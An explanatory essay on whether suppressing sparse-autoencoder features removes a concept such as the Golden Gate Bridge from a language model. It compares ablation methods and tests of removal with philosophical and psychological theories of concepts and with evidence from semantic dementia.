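# Whether suppressing a concept's component features removes the concept from a neural network

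## What does it mean to remove a concept from a network?

Interpretability research tries to work out what the numbers inside a neural network represent. Researchers can now find internal features that track recognisable things, such as French text, errors in code or a famous landmark, and can turn those features up or down while the network runs. Turning features down might be a useful way to remove a concept such as nerve gas or the sex of a job applicant. Whether it works depends on how the network stores the concept and on what counts as removal.

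The best-known feature of this kind responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, in English, Japanese and Russian text and in pictures. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, found it in Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. When they set the feature to ten times its highest normal activity, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. *Golden Gate Claude*, Anthropic's announcement for the general public, explains that the feature's activity can also be lowered.

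A model may stop mentioning a bridge after someone finds a handful of bridge features and suppresses them all. *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*, a post about a training technique that reserves a place for a chosen concept in advance, starts from the question of whether such a model can still represent the bridge. The model may have lost the concept entirely, or it may still be able to identify the bridge from a description or plan a drive across it to Marin County, and only fail to print the name. A concept here means whatever lets a person or a model sort things into a category and draw inferences about them, and printing the name is a small part of that.

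### Activations, layers and directions

A language model turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) defines a layer as a map x ↦ σ(Wx + b), which multiplies the list x by a matrix W, adds a vector b, and applies a simple nonlinear function σ to each coordinate. The entries of W and b are the weights. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same for every input. An activation is the list of numbers that a layer computes for a particular input. An intervention can change the weights or the activations, and much of what follows depends on which it changes.

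Nearly all language models are transformers, and in a transformer the layers communicate through a running total, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a plain sum:

residual stream after layer L = the token's starting vector + output of layer 1 + … + output of layer L

Each layer reads from the residual stream, which is a running total, and adds its own output to it. That output stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Editing the stream halfway through the network therefore changes what all later layers read, but it doesn't affect earlier layers or prevent later ones from adding the same information again.

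The working hypothesis is that a feature, such as the one for the bridge, corresponds to a direction in activation space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes an activation as a weighted sum, in which each feature's direction is multiplied by that feature's strength. The usual example comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector close to "queen".

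A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. Networks seem to exploit this by packing in more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. These features interfere with one another. Levine gives the smallest worked case, five features arranged as a pentagon in a plane. If two neighbouring features are both active at strength 1, a reading along either direction gives 1.31, and the extra 0.31 comes from the neighbour. The network can tolerate this interference because few features are active at once. It is a bigger problem for deleting a feature, because removing the feature's direction also removes a little of every feature that overlaps with it.

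### What a sparse autoencoder finds

Nobody hands the researcher a list of directions. The usual tool for finding them is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network whose job is to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions out of a very large stock:

x = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + e

Here b is a constant offset, dᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ is that feature's activity on this input, and e is the error, the part of x the sum doesn't capture. The SAE computes fᵢ by taking a weighted sum of the coordinates of x and setting it to zero if it is negative. Training reduces the size of e and penalises total activity, so that most features are zero on most inputs.

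Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so up to 35% could sit in e, which no feature describes. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make the same point in terms of information: an SAE's reconstruction contains strictly less information about a token than the original activation. When Templeton and colleagues edit a feature, they add e back unchanged to avoid removing everything the SAE missed, but this also preserves anything e contains about the bridge.

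The names of features may also be inaccurate. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that the strongest activations of the bridge feature are nearly all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones include other monuments and similar bridges. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that the text is unrelated to the bridge most of the time the feature is active. Both claims can be true if weak activations far outnumber strong ones.

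A concept also doesn't need a feature of its own. Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature for "large non-capital city" and another for "in New York state" would together pick out New York City. These are component features. A component feature stands for part of a concept or for one property that its members share, such as "has feathers" for bird.

### Four ways to turn a feature down

Two dimensions are enough to show how the main interventions differ. Let the bridge direction be d = (1, 0), and let a "San Francisco" feature have the direction g = (0.6, 0.8), which overlaps with it. On some sentence the bridge feature has activity f = 2, San Francisco has activity 1, the error is (0.2, 0), and the offset is zero. The activation is then

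x = 2(1, 0) + 1(0.6, 0.8) + (0.2, 0) = (2.8, 0.8)

A later layer that reads along d computes the dot product x·d, which is 2.8. Of that, 2 comes from the bridge feature, 0.6 from the San Francisco feature and 0.2 from the error.

| Intervention | Formula | Result | Reading along d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the feature's contribution | x − f d | (0.8, 0.8) | 0.8 |
| Project out the direction | x − (x·d) d | (0, 0.8) | 0 |
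| Set the feature to a negative value −c (here c = 2) | x − (f + c) d | (−1.2, 0.8) | −1.2 |
| Zero the weights that read the direction | W becomes W(I − ddᵀ) | x stays (2.8, 0.8); the layer responds as if to (0, 0.8) | 0 |

Subtraction is the gentlest of these methods. It leaves San Francisco whole, but a later layer that reads the bridge direction still gets 0.8. Projection brings that reading to exactly zero but also removes part of San Francisco, which should read 1 along g on its own and now reads 0.64. The side effects grow when there are several component features. Projecting out the bridge and then San Francisco puts a reading of −0.384 back along the bridge direction, because the two overlap. Removing the whole plane that they span avoids this, but in this two-dimensional example that means removing everything. A real model has thousands of dimensions and can tolerate losing a few,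 though not an unlimited number.

A negative setting gives a feature a value below zero, which the SAE itself would never assign. Researchers use such settings because modest ones often do little. Templeton and colleagues typically had to push a feature outside its observed range before anything interesting happened, and they suspect this is because related features were also active. At a hundred times the observed maximum, in either direction, the model typically produced nonsense. So a strong negative setting that makes a concept disappear may also have disrupted much else in the model.

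Subtraction, projection and negative settings are forms of suppression that act on activations while the model runs. They are reversible, because switching off the extra code lets the model process the next input as before. Zeroing weights changes the model itself. The formula in the table covers a layer's reading weights. For the weights V that write to the residual stream, the matching edit is (I − ddᵀ)V, which prevents the layer from adding anything along d. Only someone with a copy of the old weights can simply undo this. The difference matters in practice once a developer publishes a model's weights, since anyone who downloads them can leave out the suppression code.

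### "Absent" and "unknown"

Ablation means replacing the activity of a feature, or of some larger component, with a fixed value, and the choice of value matters. Subtracting an SAE feature's contribution amounts to zero ablation. The bridge feature is zero on most text, so later layers receive what they would have received from a sentence with no bridge in it. If the sentence is about the bridge, zero ablation therefore gives those layers a false signal that the bridge is absent.

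Mean ablation replaces the feature's value with its average over some reference set of texts. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) justifies this on the grounds that the mean would be the most general estimate of the true value if that value were withheld, so the replacement is closer to "unknown". For example, in a set of texts about San Francisco, the bridge feature might have activity 2 half of the time and 0 otherwise. Zero ablation sets the activity to 0 in every text, while mean ablation sets it to 1. Under mean ablation, every text therefore carries the same weak signal of the bridge, and the rest of the network has to rely on other cues to tell the texts apart.

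The effect of mean ablation depends on the reference set. If the feature reaches 2 on one token in ten thousand and is 0 on the rest, as might happen on general web text, its mean is 0.0002 and the two methods give nearly the same result. If every text in the set is about the bridge, the mean is about 2 and mean ablation barely affects the concept. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) states the general rule that mean ablation deletes the information that varies across the set and keeps what is constant.

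For larger components, such as an attention head (a unit that moves information from one token to another), zero doesn't mean "absent". *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value, because there is no reason to expect it to be a head's neutral state. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish two kinds of harm that zeroing a component can cause. Deletion is the loss of information the component carried. Spoofing is the insertion of false information, which may lead the model to treat the input as a different one, or leave it with a combination of signals that never occurred in training. To isolate deletion, they replace the component's output with the constant that does the least damage. On a simple name-completion task in GPT-2-small, an early language model, this constant did 11% as much damage as zero ablation for the median component,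 so most of the damage from zero ablation came from spoofing. The constant did 33% as much damage as mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average.

*On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that setting activations to zero in image classifiers did significantly less damage than replacing them with their means, so the mean is not always the safer choice. With either method, a drop in performance after ablation is a poor measure of how much of a concept has been removed.

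### Four tests of removal

"Removed" can mean at least four things, and it saves a great deal of confusion to test for them separately.

- Production: does the model still output the concept?
- Use: can it still recognise the concept and reason with it?
- Readability: can a probe still find the concept in the activations?
- Recovery: can someone bring the concept back, for instance with a little further training?

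A probe is a classifier that researchers train to detect a concept from a model's activations. They collect activations from texts with and without the concept, label them, and fit a rule, often as simple as a weighted sum with a threshold. In the example above, projection leaves the 0.8 from San Francisco. Texts that mention the city mention the bridge more often than other texts do, so a new probe can use that 0.8 to help predict whether a text mentions the bridge. Leakage is the margin by which a newly trained probe still beats chance.

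Suppose developers suppress a model's French features, as researchers have tried with a real model. Asked to reply in French, this hypothetical model always replies in English, so French has been removed by the test of production. But when someone pastes in a French rental contract and asks in English how much notice the tenant must give, the model correctly answers "three months". It can still read French, so the removal fails the test of use. A probe on the model's middle layer also easily separates French sentences from Italian ones, and after training on a few hundred French sentences, the model writes French fluently again. A developer who looked only at the replies would have wrongly concluded that the removal was complete.

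The tests can't be neatly ranked by strictness. A probe may find a concept that has no effect on the model's behaviour because the model never uses it. A simple probe may also miss a concept that the model does use, if the information is encoded in a form too complicated for the probe. The recovery test needs a baseline, because any capable model will learn French given enough French text. A suitable baseline is a similar model that never knew French. If the suppressed model learns French far sooner than that model, it had retained some of its earlier knowledge of the language.

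Which test matters depends on the purpose. Unlearning means changing a model's weights so that it no longer has specific knowledge or abilities, such as knowing how to grow dangerous pathogens. If the weights are public, the test that matters is recovery, because malicious users can train the model further themselves. For bias, the relevant tests are use and readability. A model that ranks job applicants never has to state anyone's sex, so it can pass the production test before anything is removed, even if sex affects its rankings.

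Confusing different senses of removal may matter most in safety audits. Templeton and colleagues hoped to investigate the claim that suppressing the right features gives "high assurance" that Claude will not give helpful advice on chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. If an auditor suppresses those features and gets useless answers to a thousand dangerous questions, the auditor has learned what the model produces in response to those questions. The assurance would also have to cover untested questions, including ones that never name a weapon and leave the model to infer the rest.

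## What do theories of human concepts predict when features are taken away?

To predict how a model will answer untested questions, an auditor needs some idea of how the concept depends on the suppressed features. Philosophers and psychologists have long debated how concepts depend on their features. Their five main accounts treat a concept as a definition, a summary of typical properties, a set of remembered examples, part of a theory about the world, or a symbol with no parts. These theorists rarely spelled out what removing features would do, because nobody can switch off a person's knowledge of, say, feathers at will (brain damage and blindness come closest). Still, the accounts are definite enough to imply predictions, and those predictions differ.

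### Parts and links

The prediction depends largely on what it means for features to "make up" a concept. In their survey *Concepts and Cognitive Science*, Laurence and Margolis (1999) distinguish two models. On the containment model, a concept's components are literally parts of it, as words are parts of a sentence, so nobody can think "dropped the accordion" without thinking "accordion". On the inferential model, only a readiness to draw inferences connects a concept to its components. Someone can think of red without thinking of colour, as long as they are disposed to conclude that a red thing is coloured.

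Removing "accordion" makes a larger thought impossible if "accordion" is a part of that thought. If "colour" is only linked to "red", suppressing "colour" leaves "red" usable and removes only the inference from "red" to "colour". Finding five features that are active whenever a text is about birds doesn't show whether those features are parts of the concept "bird" or only linked to it.

### Definitions

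In the classical theory, the oldest account, a concept is a definition. *The Classical Theory of Concepts*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes it as a set of conditions that are individually necessary and jointly sufficient. The standard example is "bachelor", which breaks down into "unmarried", "male" and "adult". Margolis and Laurence explain that a person decides whether something is a bird by checking each component of the concept against the object, and that one failure rules the object out.

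Suppose we define a bird as something that has feathers and a beak. A sparrow meets this definition. If someone applying it is falsely told that the sparrow has no feathers, or that it has no beak, they will conclude that it isn't a bird. Removing both features has the same result as removing one, because failing either condition is enough to rule the sparrow out. Removing flight has no effect, because flying isn't in the definition.

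By contrast, deleting a condition from the definition itself can make it too broad. A checker that requires only a beak still accepts every bird, but it also accepts turtles, which have beaks. An experimenter who tested it only on sparrows, bats and mice would miss the error.

The trouble with the classical theory is that hardly anyone can produce a definition that works. Laurence and Margolis retell the philosopher Jerry Fodor's attempt to define the verb "paint". "Cover with paint" is too broad, because an exploding paint factory covers bystanders with paint without painting them. Requiring a person to do the covering still wrongly includes someone who kicks over a bucket and covers their new shoes with paint. Requiring that the person intend to cover the surface still wrongly includes Michelangelo, who intentionally covered the Sistine Chapel ceiling with paint but was painting a picture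 on the ceiling, not painting the ceiling.

People's judgments also seem to conflict with the idea that concepts are definitions. In *Natural categories* (1978), 30 students decided in two sessions whether each of 540 items belonged to a category. They agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber isn't, but they disagreed about cases like bookends and often changed their own answers between sessions. A defender of definitions can reply that a definition may be exactly as vague as the concept. "Black cat" means something that is black and a cat, and a dark grey cat is a borderline case of both the phrase and its definition. This answers the objection about vagueness, but defenders still have to supply the missing definitions.

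Some concepts do seem to have necessary conditions. Laurence and Margolis imagine a man who sincerely insists that he killed his father and that his father is alive and well. We would naturally conclude that he means something odd by "killed". So the classical prediction of sudden failure may hold for concepts such as "kill", "even number" and "grandmother", even if it is wrong for "bird".

### Prototypes

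Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, looked for the shared attributes that definitions would need. They took six everyday categories, including fruit, furniture and vehicles, with 20 members each, and had 400 students list the attributes of individual members, with a minute and a half for each. Four of the categories had exactly one attribute that applied to all 20 members, and the other two had none. Even the universal attributes often didn't distinguish the category from others, since "you eat it" is true of all fruit but also of bread. Each category was held together by a large number of attributes that many members had and some lacked. People rated the members that shared the most attributes with the rest as the best examples.

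On a prototype account, a concept records the properties its members tend to have, and an object belongs if it has enough of them. Laurence and Margolis illustrate this with a simple scoring rule from the psychologist Amos Tversky. They give "bird" six features: flies, sings, lays eggs, is small, nests in trees and eats insects. If the features are weighted equally, an object gains one point for each feature it has and loses one for each it lacks. A robin has all six and scores 6, while a chicken has only one, laying eggs, and scores 1 − 5 = −4.

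Under this rule, marking the robin as a non-singer lowers its score by two points, because a shared feature becomes a missing one. Leaving singing out of the comparison lowers it by only one. The chicken *gains* a point when singing is left out, because it doesn't sing. If the cut-off is low enough to include chickens at −4, a robin can have any five of its six features marked as missing and still count as a bird, but a chicken marked as not laying eggs would no longer count. As features are removed, a prototype concept should therefore weaken gradually, with atypical members dropping out first.

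Real features don't all have equal weight. Rosch and Mervis connect their results to cue validity, which is how often a cue occurs in the category divided by how often it occurs overall. In a world of two feathered birds and two furry mammals, feathers have a cue validity of 1 for birds. If one of the birds and one of the mammals can fly, flying has a cue validity of 0.5, so it doesn't help tell birds from mammals. Removing a cue should impair categorization in proportion to the cue's validity, not to how often people mention it.

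These predictions come from the scoring rule more than from the original research. Rosch warned that her principles concern how categories form in a culture and are not a model of how adults process them.

Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman found a problem with inferring prototypes from typicality ratings. Laurence and Margolis report that their participants rated 8 a better example of an even number than 34, and were quicker to recognise it as even. Yet the same participants all agreed that a number is either even or it isn't. Because people give graded typicality ratings for a concept with a perfectly good definition, such ratings can't show that a concept lacks one.

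One response is to split the concept into a quick identification procedure, which uses typical features, and a slower core, which determines what counts as an instance when there is time to think. Someone may recognise grandmothers by their grey hair while knowing that a grandmother is a mother of a parent. Suppressing "grey hair" would then slow recognition or cause mistakes under time pressure, but it would not change the considered answer. Measuring only quick answers would therefore overestimate how much of the concept had been removed.

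### Remembered examples

Perhaps people don't summarise their categories at all. Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, proposed that a person classifies a new object by its similarity to individual examples stored in memory. Two rules do the work. The similarity of two objects is a product with one factor per feature:

similarity(i, j) = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ

Each factor is 1 if the objects match on that feature, and a number between 0 and 1 if they don't. The probability of calling an object a bird is then its total similarity to stored birds as a share of its total similarity to everything stored:

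P(bird) = (sum of similarities to stored birds) / (sum of similarities to all stored examples)

In this example, each animal is coded for the features "feathers", "beak" and "flies", in that order, with 1 for present and 0 for absent. Memory holds two birds, a robin (1, 1, 1) and a penguin (1, 1, 0), and two other animals, a bat (0, 0, 1) and a mouse (0, 0, 0). Each mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.2. A new animal, a sparrow (1, 1, 1), matches the robin on every feature, for a similarity of 1, and differs from the penguin only in flying, for 0.2. It differs from the bat on two features (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04) and from the mouse on all three (0.008). P(bird) is the birds' share of the total similarity, 1.2/1.248, or 0.96.

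Taking a feature away can mean treating it as unknown or as absent. Medin and Schaffer represent inattention by raising a feature's mismatch factor, and at a factor of 1 the feature drops out of the comparison, as if it were unknown whether a sparrow has feathers. Setting the sparrow's feathers to 0 instead represents the sparrow as having none.

| Change to the sparrow | Similarity to robin, penguin | Similarity to bat, mouse | P(bird) |
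|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 0.2 | 0.04, 0.008 | 0.96 |
| Flies ignored | 1, 1 | 0.04, 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Feathers ignored | 1, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.04 | 0.83 |
| Feathers and beak ignored | 1, 0.2 | 1, 0.2 | 0.50 |
| Feathers set to 0 | 0.2, 0.04 | 0.2, 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Feathers and beak set to 0 | 0.04, 0.008 | 1, 0.2 | 0.04 |

Ignoring flight makes the penguin a perfect match, but it has no net effect because it brings the mouse closer by the same factor. Ignoring feathers does limited damage, because the beak still separates the birds from the mammals. Setting feathers to 0 is much worse, because no bird then meets the definition "feathers and beak", and the stored examples leave the sparrow evenly balanced between birds and mammals.

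The value 0.50 appears twice in the table, for different reasons. When feathers and beak are both ignored, no useful information is left. When only feathers are set to 0, the beak is evidence that the animal is a bird, but the apparent lack of feathers is equally strong evidence against it. When the beak is also set to 0, the sparrow looks exactly like a bat, so the result is a confident wrong answer. An experimenter who saw P(bird) fall to 0.04 might report that the concept had vanished, even though all the stored birds are still there.

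The turtle has no feathers, a beak and no flight (0, 1, 0), so its score starts at 0.50. Ignoring feathers raises its score to 0.83, the same as the sparrow's. Removing a feature can therefore broaden a concept as well as weaken it, and a test that uses only real birds will miss the broadening.

In this example, a prototype account would give much the same answers, because feathers and beak each multiply the odds in favour of "bird" by five, which is equivalent to adding a fixed amount of evidence for each. The two accounts make different predictions when a *combination* of features matters. Medin and Schaffer describe a task from animal learning research in which the animal must go right if the objects in front of it are white and left if they are black. White, black, left and right are each rewarded half of the time, so none of them predicts reward alone. A model that adds up evidence from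 separate features can't learn the task. A model that stores the two rewarded combinations and the two unrewarded ones, again with a mismatch factor of 0.2, gives "white, right" a 0.72 chance of belonging with the rewarded pair. Ignoring colour lowers this to 0.50. A feature with no predictive value by itself can therefore be essential, and choosing which features to suppress by their individual correlation with the concept would miss it.

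Multiplication can also make stored examples produce the same result as a definition. A mannequin resembles a person in many ways, but nobody takes it for one, and Medin and Schaffer point out that a single mismatch with a factor near 0 can outweigh any number of matches. If the mismatch factor for feathers were 0.001, a sparrow with its feathers set to 0 would have a P(bird) of about 0.005, as if it had failed a necessary condition. If feathers were ignored instead, P(bird) would still be 0.83. Zeroing one feature therefore can't distinguish a definition from a set of examples in which that feature has a large weight.

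The psychologist Robert Nosofsky extended this into the generalized context model, which handles features that vary by degree. It first adds up the differences between two objects into a distance, with an attention weight w for each feature, and then converts the distance into a similarity:

d = w₁|x₁ − y₁| + w₂|x₂ − y₂| + …, and similarity = e^(−d)

*Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality* points out that adding distances in this way and taking the exponential gives Medin and Schaffer's multiplication rule. With a weight of 1.61, each full mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.2, while a weight of 0 removes the feature's effect.

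Exemplar theorists most needed to explain the evidence for prototypes from experiments in which people learn to sort patterns. Participants often classify a category's average pattern, which they have never seen, as accurately as the patterns they trained on, and they forget less about it over a few days, which suggests that they store a summary of the category. Medin and Schaffer reply that the average pattern resembles many stored examples, so people can classify it without a separate record. They treat forgetting as a general rise in the mismatch factors. In one of their examples, raising every factor from 0.1 to 0.4 lowers correct classification of a new pattern from 91% to 69%, so their model produces gradual loss without a stored summary. Across four experiments with geometric shapes and drawings of faces, their model fitted people's choices better than models that add up separate features.

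The prototype and exemplar accounts may also be closer than their defenders suggest. *Relation between the Rational Model and the Context Model of Categorization* proves that the exemplar model is a special case of a model that stores clusters, in which each cluster contains a single example. With a few large clusters, the same model behaves more like a set of prototypes. A learner could fall anywhere between these two cases, and how sharply it responds to the loss of a feature would depend on where it falls.

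If a model stores examples, we can also remove those examples instead of features. If we remove the robin from memory, the model can still compare the sparrow with the penguin, and P(bird) is 0.81. If we remove both birds, P(bird) is 0, even though the sparrow still has its feathers, its beak and its ability to fly.

### Theories and hidden causes

Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin argued in 1985 that similarity alone can't explain why things belong to the same category. Any two things are alike in countless ways, and they thought people use their knowledge of causes to pick out the ways that matter. In one of their examples, a party guest jumps into a swimming pool fully clothed, and the others conclude that he is drunk. Nobody lists "jumps into pools" as a feature of drunk people. The guests classify him as drunk because drunkenness would explain what he did.

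On this view, a concept is part of an intuitive theory. *Knowledge enrichment and conceptual change in folkbiology* (Johnson, 1998) describes such theories as structures that determine what kinds of things a person thinks the world contains and provide a causal understanding of it. By contrast, the prototype account left little room for people to actively revise their concepts or apply them reflectively, according to *The Theory-Theory of Concepts* in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

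The best-known evidence comes from stories about altered animals. The developmental psychologist Frank Keil told children about a raccoon that someone changed step by step to resemble a skunk. By the end, according to JoVE, a publisher of scientific videos, it was black with a white stripe and had implanted glands that made it smell. Younger children tended to accept that it had become a skunk, but older children insisted that it was still a raccoon. The older children did accept that a tyre could become a shoe, so they weren't rejecting every change of identity.

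*Similarity chains in the transformational paradigm* (Pothos, Hahn and Prat-Sala, 2009) summarises a similar story that the psychologist Lance Rips gave to adults. Toxic waste changes a bird until it looks like an insect, but it can still mate with other birds and produce normal chicks. On average, participants rated the animal more likely to be a bird than an insect.

Neither a prototype nor a set of remembered birds predicts this result from appearance alone. But the stories also tell readers that the skunk-like animal began life as a raccoon and that the insect-like animal has chicks. Readers infer the category from the animal's history or offspring. Without these facts, the theory view gives no reason to expect anyone to guess right. It therefore predicts that a person can recover a concept after losing all its typical features, as long as they keep some facts that the concept would explain.

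The view also predicts that removing a feature does more damage the more other features it causes, even among features that are equally common in birds. Pothos and colleagues describe work by Steven Sloman, Bradley Love and Woo-kyoung Ahn, who argued that an animal's internal features carry more weight because changing them would change many other features. Bones affect flight, size and shape, for example, while the colour of a feather affects very little.

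Psychological essentialism is the hypothesis that people believe members of a natural category share a hidden essence, even if they don't know what it is or leave that question to experts. Most people couldn't explain what inside a raccoon makes it a raccoon, and many would say "DNA" with only a vague idea of what DNA is. Belief in an essence could act as a placeholder that keeps a concept in use even when everything specific a person believes about the category turns out to be wrong.

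The evidence for essences is mixed. Barbara Malt asked which liquids people call water and found that their beliefs about how much H₂O a liquid contains only partly explained their answers. For example, tea is mostly H₂O, but people don't call it water. Pothos and colleagues cite this finding along with a reply from Ahn and others that the ambiguity of the word "water" may have confused the participants. Tobia (2017) tested the Twin Earth thought experiment, in which a distant planet has a liquid that behaves exactly like water but is chemically different. Philosophers usually say that the liquid isn't water. Tobia found that ordinary people apply two opposing criteria, only one of which concerns deep causal properties, and that context affects their judgment.

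Pothos and colleagues tested whether people classify things by essence or by similarity. They showed 62 students drawings of imaginary aliens and told them that exhaust fumes from a spaceship had changed every feature of the creatures. Students who also saw an intermediate stage, with half of the features changed, were more likely to say that the final creatures were still the same kind. With animals from Earth, the results fitted essentialism better. For these animals, the researchers expected slow change over generations to suggest evolution, and so a new species. The same loss of features can therefore have opposite effects, depending on what people know about the subject. That makes the theory view more plausible for familiar concepts but also harder to test, because predicting a person's judgment requires knowing which beliefs they will apply.

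Another problem is that people with different theories can share a concept. Laurence and Margolis give the example of "human being". Some people believe that humans have immortal souls, and others that they are only complicated arrangements of particles. If each group's theory *were* its concept, the two groups would be talking about different things and couldn't disagree. Essentialists can answer that both groups share the placeholder and argue about what fills it. But they would then be conceding that the detailed theory isn't the concept itself, which is very close to Fodor's view.

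### Concepts without parts

Fodor defended atomism, the view that most simple concepts have no internal structure. On his account, "bird" is a mental symbol that means *bird* because birds reliably cause it to occur, and no belief about feathers is part of its meaning. Laurence and Margolis describe one of the main arguments for atomism, which comes from Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam. People once thought smallpox was a divine punishment or the result of bad blood. They were wrong *about smallpox*, so they must have had a concept of it even though their most basic beliefs about it were false.

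If atomism is correct, suppressing the features "feathers", "beak" and "flies" can't remove "bird", because they were never parts of it. But it may block the ways a person usually arrives at the concept. Someone who no longer notices feathers will often fail to recognise a sparrow, but should still understand the word "bird", or a friend who points and says there is one in the tree. Conversely, someone who lost only the symbol for "bird" should still be able to report that an animal has feathers and a beak and is building a nest, but not to think that it is a bird.

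The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet could be such a symbol, or it could be a total that the network computes from several component features, as a prototype account would predict. In either case, a single direction could become active for the bridge. To tell the two apart, an experimenter would have to suppress the components and see whether the bridge feature still responds to the bridge's name.

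Atomism has trouble explaining how people learn concepts. If a concept has no parts, nobody can learn it by putting parts together, and Fodor at one time concluded that nearly all simple concepts, including "carburettor", must be innate. Atomism also doesn't explain by itself why a robin seems a better example of a bird than a chicken does, or why killing obviously entails death. Laurence and Margolis suggest keeping the atom and attaching several kinds of structure to it, such as a prototype for quick recognition and a theory for reflection. These structures would then explain most of what psychologists measure. On this view, destroying a concept's attached structures would not by itself destroy the atom.

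### More than one thing to remove

The philosopher Edouard Machery argues that prototypes, exemplars and theories are different kinds of thing, which hold different information and take part in different mental processes. A person usually has all three for a category such as dogs. Machery concludes that they have too little in common to form a single kind that psychologists could discover general truths about, and he recommends that psychologists stop using the term "concept".

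An obvious reply is that the three are parts of one larger concept. Machery answers that parts of one concept ought to work together, while these can lead to conflicting judgments about the same object. The Twin Earth results fit this well, since people seem to have two criteria that conflict. A milder option is to accept that there are several kinds of concepts. Medin, Lynch and Solomon (2000), in *Are There Kinds of Concepts?*, argue that it is useful to distinguish concepts by structure, process and content, without giving up the general term "concept".

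Machery's argument is weaker against a definition of "concept" by function, because several different things can serve the same function. But if he is right about people and networks are similar, removing the bird prototype could leave remembered birds and biological knowledge intact. A model might fail to recognise a photograph of a sparrow and still infer that the chick of two sparrows is a bird. The test of use, which is one test of removal, would then give a mixed result.

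### Predictions for ablation experiments

In a network, zero ablation of an SAE feature corresponds roughly to setting "feathers" to 0. Mean ablation instead uses the feature's average over a reference set, so how close it comes to ignoring feathers depends on that set. If half of the reference animals have feathers, the mean is 0.5. The sparrow is then equally far from birds and mammals on that feature, so feathers cancel out and Nosofsky's formula gives a P(bird) of 0.83, the same as if the comparison had ignored them. If only one animal in ten has feathers, the mean is 0.1 and P(bird) falls to 0.58, not far from the 0.50 that zeroing gives. An experimenter could mistake the difference between 0.83 and 0.58 for evidence about how the model stores the concept.

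The choice of test items matters just as much. Separating the accounts requires typical members of the category, atypical members, lookalikes from outside it, and indirect descriptions that mention no typical feature. For example, an experimenter needs atypical birds to see whether the network stops classifying them as birds before it does so for typical ones, and non-birds such as turtles to see whether it starts classifying them as birds. The predictions below assume that the experimenter has found the relevant features. A network may fit one account for "even number" and another for "bird".

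| Account | One feature treated as unknown | One feature treated as absent | Most or all typical features removed | Result that would single it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Members still pass, and some lookalikes now pass too | Every member fails if the feature is necessary; otherwise no effect | No further loss after the first necessary feature | One feature causes a sudden, complete loss, equally for typical and atypical members |
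| Prototype | Small loss, in proportion to the feature's weight | Larger loss | Gradual decline, with atypical members going first | Evidence lost from separate features adds up |
| Remembered examples | Loss depends on which stored examples the feature kept apart | Members may join a rival category with confidence | Chance level if unknown; wrong category if absent | A feature that predicts nothing alone is essential in combination |
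| Theory | Little loss if other facts point to the same explanation | The model can explain the absence away, as with a plucked chicken | Concept still available from parentage, history or effects | Removing a cause does more harm than removing an equally common effect |
| Atomism | Recognition less reliable, concept intact | Recognition worse, concept intact | Concept still available through its name | Removing one simple feature abolishes the concept and leaves knowledge of feathers, beaks and flight |

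## Which account fits the evidence from people and from networks?

Semantic dementia is a brain disease that slowly destroys people's knowledge of what things are and what words mean. Parts of the temporal lobes shrink, but perception, grammar and day-to-day memory stay nearly normal until late in the disease. Asked "How's your comprehension?", a patient may reply fluently, "What's comprehension?" Nobody chooses which features these patients lose, but they lose them in a fairly regular order, and any account of concepts has to explain that order.

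### Which features people lose first

In *Structure and Deterioration of Semantic Memory*, Rogers, Lambon Ralph and colleagues (2004) asked four healthy people and three patients, at early, middle and late stages of the disease, to draw 56 animals and objects from their names alone. A feature counted as omitted if all four healthy people drew it and the patient didn't, and as wrongly added if only the patient drew it. The patients almost never omitted features that most animals share, such as legs. They more often omitted features typical of one category, such as a bird's wings, and they omitted distinctive features most often. The features they wrongly added were disproportionately the widely shared ones, such as four legs on a swan.

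Patients' knowledge of camels declines in the same order. According to *Disorders of representation and control in semantic cognition*, patients often still know that a camel has a mouth when their knowledge of its hump is badly degraded. For *Drawing from name in semantic dementia reveals graded object knowledge representations* (2024), Anand, Patterson and colleagues collected drawings from 19 patients, some of them over several years. One patient first drew a duck with a beak and two legs, but from a year later onward drew it with four legs and a squarish body. Naming declines in the same way. The paper also cites an earlier patient who, over 18 months, named a picture of an elephant as "elephant", "horse", "horse" and then "animal".

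The meaning of a word doesn't disappear all at once, either. Rogers and colleagues gave two severely impaired patients a word and two pictures, and asked which picture matched. The patients did worst when the wrong picture was closely related, such as a penguin for "duck", and best when unrelated, such as a trumpet. They still knew something about what "duck" meant, but not enough to tell a duck from other birds.

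A prototype account predicts gradual loss of this kind, but stored examples also produce it if forgetting raises the mismatch factors, as Medin and Schaffer proposed. Suppose a camel differs from a horse on two features and from a lorry on ten. With a factor of 0.2, someone choosing between "camel" and "horse" is right 96% of the time. If damage raises every factor to 0.8, this falls to 61%, but the same person can still tell a camel from a lorry 90% of the time. Semantic dementia is therefore evidence against sudden, all-or-nothing loss for everyday categories, but it doesn't favour either prototypes or stored examples.

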